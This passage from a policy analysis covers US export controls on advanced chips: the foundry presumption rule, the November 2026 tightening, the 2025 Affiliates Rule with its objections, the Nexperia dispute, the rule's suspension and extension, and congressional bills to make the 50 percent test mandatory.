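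Foundries had previously relied largely on what customers told them and on a list of warning signs. Red Flag 19, for example, applied to products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, so a customer could avoid this red flag by staying below 50 billion. A customer could also order a modest die and have a packaging company build it into a much more powerful product. Foundries could not always check for themselves, because some contracts barred them from analysing the design file, and performance is hard to judge from that file anyway.

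The 2025 rule relies on facts that are harder to misstate. A foundry always knows which manufacturing process it is using. If a logic chip uses a process of roughly 16 nanometres or below, the foundry must presume that it is a restricted data centre chip and get a licence to export it, unless it can rebut the presumption. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) sets out the ways to do so:

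- The designer is on BIS's approved list or meets its criteria for an "authorized" designer, and attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and verifies the number of transistors in the final chip.
- A packaging company approved by BIS packages the chip and verifies the number.

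The usual transistor limit is 30 billion, according to the Korean-language news article *US closes "fast track" for AI chips routed through Southeast Asia* (Lee, 2026).

Sophgo's orders would probably have failed every one of these tests, so TSMC would have needed a licence even if it had believed Sophgo. The dies used a 7-nanometre process, so the presumption would have applied whatever Sophgo claimed about their performance. BIS's approved list contains no mainland Chinese designers. TSMC could not have verified the final chip if it delivered bare dies for packaging in China.

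Whether BIS was enforcing the foundry rule came into dispute in 2026. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), argued that the rule created only the presumption and took its worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, she wrote, it "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the requirement that made it work. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee, saw an ambiguity that foundries might exploit, though as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule.

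The dispute mainly concerned designers outside China. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. But that prohibition already existed when TSMC supplied Sophgo, and it did not help a foundry that failed to recognise a front company. The presumption was useful because it applied whether or not the foundry recognised the front.

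### The November 2026 tightening

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, deals mainly with overseas data centres but also narrows the ways to rebut the presumption. A verified transistor count is no longer enough for the designers it affects. They must be approved or authorised designers, or the foundry needs a licence. Lee explains that this applies to designers located in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. It also covers Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. According to Lee, the aim is to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from splitting a design into chips that each fall below the limit.

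Ownership matters here in a different way than under the Affiliates Rule. A foundry has to ask where the customer's ultimate parent is based, whether or not BIS has listed that parent. Sophgo would have been affected simply because it was a Chinese designer. A front company outside China whose owners hid their Chinese connections could still try to use the transistor-count routes, but the foundry or an approved packaging company would have to verify the count.

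TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) carried a Reuters report that TSMC had halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. The curbs would generally limit Chinese designers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. In its guidance, TSMC also called for closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, Europe and the United States.

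A Reuters source said that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the day the rule took effect. Reuters could not verify how those orders worked. MERICS had reported after the first teardown that the United States asked TSMC to stop shipping AI chips at 7 nanometres or below to all Chinese customers. If the source is right, that request did not end the trade, or TSMC judged that the later orders fell below the performance limits.

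The new restrictions also affect chips unrelated to data centres. In *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, Morales (2026) pointed to chips for smartphones, televisions and cars, some made on 14- and 16-nanometre processes that are about a decade old. This could hurt Huawei indirectly. Patel and colleagues (2025) argued that TSMC's production of phone chips for Xiaomi and Oppo freed SMIC to make more AI processors. If those customers lose access to TSMC and turn to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei for its factory capacity.

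## The calls to close the gap, the objections and the suspension

Members of Congress spent almost two years asking BIS to cover the affiliates of listed firms before it did so. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review of BIS on 7 December 2023. In the committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), he accused the agency of allowing a "virtually unrestricted flow" of American technology to companies under Communist Party control.

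According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, McCaul wanted each Entity List designation to cover the listed company's entire corporate network, and asked BIS to adopt the Treasury's 50 percent rule "at the very least". He also wanted BIS to refuse all exports to China of items controlled for national security reasons, whoever the buyer was. Such exports made up only about 1 percent of US exports to China in 2021, according to another legal summary, *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, and the committee thought losing them would hardly affect trade relations.

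The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended a similar combination in its economic strategy of the same month. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Customs Reform, Export Controls Can Help Reset China Ties, Report Says* summarises it as licence requirements for the subsidiaries of listed firms and country-wide controls on specific technologies.

### The letters about Huawei's factories

In October 2024, the chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They described three unlisted factories, SwaySure, Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn, as part of Huawei's chip network (Select Committee on the CCP, 2024). BIS had listed PXW in 2022 because it might divert goods to another listed party. The congressmen argued that the same risk applied to SwaySure and Pengxinxu, which had the same state owner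 as PXW and reportedly had ties to Huawei.

Some of their evidence was thin. The footnotes cite posts on a Chinese discussion forum and a question-and-answer site as evidence of SwaySure's research links with Huawei. A year later, the committee strengthened the case for a common owner by tracing the ownership through corporate records.

BIS listed all three factories on 2 December 2024. Two days later Moolenaar, this time writing alone, complained to Raimondo about the terms (Select Committee on the CCP (2024)). SiEn faced a presumption of denial, but SwaySure and Pengxinxu had "special carve outs" that still gave them access to certain American technology. SMIC's Beijing company faced a presumption of denial, its Shanghai company had an exemption for equipment designed for 200-millimetre wafers, and its Shenzhen company came under a third policy. BIS had also created a licence exception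 for restricted factories. Moolenaar thought it odd to try a "fab-by-fab approach" when Chinese firms were already getting around controls applied entity by entity.

These complaints are about licensing terms. An ownership rule would not fix those terms, because any leniency BIS shows a listed owner would also apply to its subsidiaries.

The Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* came out on 7 October 2025, eight days after the Affiliates Rule took effect. It still recommended that "any affiliate" of a listed chipmaking company automatically face the same restrictions. The summary of this recommendation gives no ownership percentage. If "affiliate" means a company at least half owned by listed firms, the committee was endorsing the rule BIS had just adopted, but if it includes sister companies, the committee wanted a considerably broader one. The committee also wanted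 exporters to sell chipmaking tools only to their final users, notify BIS of the exports and put location tracking on the machines. Those measures would help when a machine is moved to another factory after a lawful sale, a problem that ownership tests cannot address.

### Ownership, control or the whole country

BIS chose the Treasury's 50 percent ownership threshold because exporters already knew it. In the Federal Register, BIS kept the power to list a company below the threshold by name if there was evidence against that company, and to exempt a company above the threshold that posed no significant risk of diversion. It did not treat the threshold as settled, and one heading in its explanation refers to the need for "the Affiliates Rule, or a Stricter Rule".

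A lower threshold would catch more companies without changing the type of question that exporters have to answer. A 30 percent threshold would have covered Inspur Electronic when BIS listed Inspur Group in 2023, if Inspur Group then held the reported one-third stake. Listed firms would also find it harder to escape the rule by selling a few shares. But exporters would have to find smaller holdings, often in countries with poor ownership records, and could no longer rely on the threshold they use for Treasury sanctions. The rule would also cover more companies that a listed firm has invested in but does not run.

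A control test would depend on who directs a company, regardless of who owns its shares. It fits the Huawei network better, because Huawei is suspected of directing factories that Shenzhen's government owns. But exporters can add up shareholdings, whereas they have to judge control from evidence such as board seats, former employees and supply contracts. Under strict liability, an exporter that made a reasonable judgement could still break the law. BIS's compromise is to treat signs of control as a red flag. This seems sensible for ordinary exporters, but BIS still has to investigate the hardest cases itself and list the companies by name.

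In his November 2025 testimony, McGuire doubted that any approach based on the buyer's identity would be enough. The unlisted companies that concerned him included new SMIC factories in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, "cutouts" that he says help the memory maker YMTC get restricted equipment, and GTX Semiconductor, which he says was created to bypass the restrictions on its listed parent, ICRD. He also named CXMT and the parent company of Huali, a chipmaker that he says is developing a 7-nanometre process. An ownership rule might cover the SMIC factories and GTX, depending on the size of the stakes, but it does not extend upwards to parent companies.

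McGuire still wanted BIS to list the parents and subsidiaries of China's leading chip and tool companies, under a policy of denial. His argument was that "entity-based measures alone cannot keep pace" with China's construction of factories and its complicated corporate structures. He therefore proposed country-wide controls on two groups of machines:

- All tools that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that factories use for every advanced chip.
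- Tools that BIS already treats as chokepoints but restricts only for certain Chinese factories, including all deep-ultraviolet lithography machines.

Such controls would apply to a Chinese factory whether it belonged to SMIC, to Shenzhen or to an owner of no particular interest. McGuire argued that they are relatively easy to implement and leave far fewer opportunities for diversion inside China. The committee made the same two proposals, partly because state-owned enterprises provided 69 percent of the five leading toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. A rule that depends on which state company holds which shares is easy to get around if the government owns most of the buyers.

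The disadvantage of these controls is that they would stop a lot of trade. The three American toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024, according to McGuire, and each of the major toolmakers earns about 40 percent of its revenue there. Factories also use 300-millimetre tools for many older chips, as far back as the 90-nanometre generation of two decades ago, so the ban would affect companies with no connection to a listed firm or to AI. McGuire regards this as an advantage, because he also wants to prevent China from dominating the market for older chips. Someone who only wants to keep restricted firms from buying through subsidiaries could reasonably consider the ban too broad.

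A country-wide American ban would also need Dutch and Japanese cooperation, or foreign toolmakers would take the lost sales. McGuire wanted to suspend allied countries' exemption from the foreign direct product rule until they matched the American controls. The committee likewise proposed using that rule if the allies did not do so. An ownership test avoids the largest commercial losses, but it also needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

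### Who has to trace the owners

Exporters objected to the Affiliates Rule mainly because they could no longer rely on a government list. Before the rule, they could search for a customer's name in the Consolidated Screening List, an official database that combines several lists of restricted parties. BIS acknowledged that this database would no longer show every foreign company that needed a licence under the Entity List. It also acknowledged that tracing ownership would take more time and money, especially where a listed firm is privately held and publishes little about its investments.

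Kharon, which sells data for this kind of screening, estimated in June 2025 that a 50 percent rule would immediately cover thousands more subsidiaries, few of them named on any government list. Kharon stands to gain if exporters need more ownership data, but the scale is believable because large Chinese groups often have many subsidiaries.

BIS replied that exporters should already be doing this work to comply with Treasury sanctions. Commercial vendors sell the necessary ownership analysis. BIS said it might publish guidance on particular companies or add them to the list by name. It also said that it considers an exporter's knowledge when calculating the penalty, though not when deciding whether a violation occurred.

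The reply is only partly convincing. Exporters with a good sanctions programme know how to add up shareholdings, but they have been looking for owners under Treasury sanctions. They would now have to look for ownership by every firm on the Entity List, and many of those firms are not under Treasury sanctions. Foreign companies that resell American goods must also follow the rule, and some may never have needed a full Treasury screening programme.

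BIS expected the rule to produce few licence applications. It estimated 170 more a year from the change to the Entity List and 245 from the whole rule, which also covered a separate list of military end users and some parties under Treasury sanctions. It also expected 35 more requests a year for exemption or removal. At BIS's figures of 29.4 minutes per application and 15 hours per appeal, the extra paperwork comes to about 645 hours a year across all companies.

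That total leaves out most of what worried exporters. An exporter might investigate 500 customers, find that listed firms own two of them, and drop both because BIS would probably refuse a licence. BIS would then receive no application. The estimate of 170 therefore does not contradict Kharon's count of thousands, and neither figure measures the cost of checking customers.

Companies also had little time to prepare. BIS released the rule on 29 September 2025 and put it into effect the same day without first asking for comments, as export control law allows. Goods already on their way could still be delivered until 29 October. A temporary general licence, which spared companies from applying individually, covered shipments to listed firms' affiliates in many allied countries. In most destinations, it also covered joint ventures between such affiliates and unlisted companies from the United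 States or those countries. The licence was due to expire after about two months, though BIS gave both 28 November and 1 December as the date.

### Nexperia and China's objections

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips used in cars, became the best-known example of the rule's possible side effects. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule covered Nexperia as soon as it took effect. The next day, 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at the company. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese operation, and carmakers warned of shortages.

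The immediate cause of the shortages was China's export ban, though the prospect of the American rule was part of the background to the dispute. The Dutch government said that it had acted because of how Nexperia's chief executive was running the company, and denied that Washington had pressed it to intervene. But Dutch court documents show that American officials had told the Dutch months earlier that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption. The rule's licence requirements had little time to disrupt Nexperia's business, and the temporary general licence allowed shipments to the company in the Netherlands to continue.

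China's commerce ministry objected to the Affiliates Rule as soon as BIS announced it, accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. The complaint about breadth has some force, because the rule restricts subsidiaries without any finding about what each one has done. BIS answers that ownership by a listed firm itself creates a risk of diversion, and that a subsidiary can apply for an exemption. This shifts the burden from BIS, which had to justify listing a subsidiary under the old standard, to the subsidiary, which has to justify its own removal.

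### The suspension and its extension

BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025. In its Federal Register (2025) notice, BIS did not mention China and gave no reason beyond saying that it would continue to evaluate US interests in relation to these affiliates. A legal commentary on LexBlog attributes the suspension to trade negotiations with China.

The suspension was meant to last one year, and the notice that imposed it scheduled the restrictions to return automatically on 10 November 2026. A few days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, again without giving a reason. BIS had made no further change by 6 December 2026.

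The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the extension to the truce, and China's measures support that reading. On 9 November 2026 China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American companies and organisations, also for two months. China had barred exports of dual-use goods to them in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Ma (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that China had also prolonged its suspension of additional tariffs, special port fees and measures against another 11 American companies. Chinese experts quoted in the article urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage.

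These suspensions are hard to reconcile with the reasons BIS gave for the rule. In September 2025 BIS concluded that the legally distinct standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" national security or foreign policy interests. Six weeks later it restored that standard, which will have been back in place for 14 months when the present suspension ends. The government may have judged that the truce was worth the added risk, or that the threat of bringing the rule back was useful in negotiations. BIS has not publicly argued either point.

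BIS also has not given its view of the objections. The government's website shows 29 comments on the original rule. BIS said in both suspension notices that it had not considered the comments but would do so in future rulemaking. Its question about a threshold below 50 percent therefore remains open.

### Bills to write the rule into law

Two months before BIS acted, Keith Self, a Texas Republican, and Ed Case, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *STOP Shells Act* (2025). Under the text of *H.R. 4530* (2025), the Commerce Secretary "is authorized to and shall apply" the licence requirement to affiliates in which listed firms together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. BIS already had the authority to adopt such a test, but the words "and shall" would make it mandatory. The bill was still in committee in 2026.

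Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee welcomed the Affiliates Rule when it appeared. Self presented his bill as a way to make BIS's decision permanent (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, Colleagues Commend Trump Administration's Closure of BIS Loophole*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, also wanted to put the rule into law (Inside Trade, *Foreign Affairs chair*, 2025). After the suspension, McCaul began work on his own 50 percent bill (Fortnam, *Rep. McCaul plans legislation to create ‘50 percent’ Entity List rule*, 2025). He announced it at the hearing where McGuire testified, without mentioning that BIS had just suspended a similar rule.

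In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more modest bill, H.R. 8169, which would speed up consideration of proposed changes to the Entity List, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The bill could shorten the time a newly created subsidiary can buy freely, but BIS would still have to find the company and list it by name.

Congress could also use the annual defence bill to make the 50 percent test mandatory. It passed the Export Control Reform Act, the main source of BIS's authority, as part of the 2019 defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) reviewed the 2027 bill in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* in mid-October, after the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version. Unless Congress makes the test mandatory, in that bill or another, BIS can keep postponing the rule by publishing a new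 notice, as it did in November 2026.
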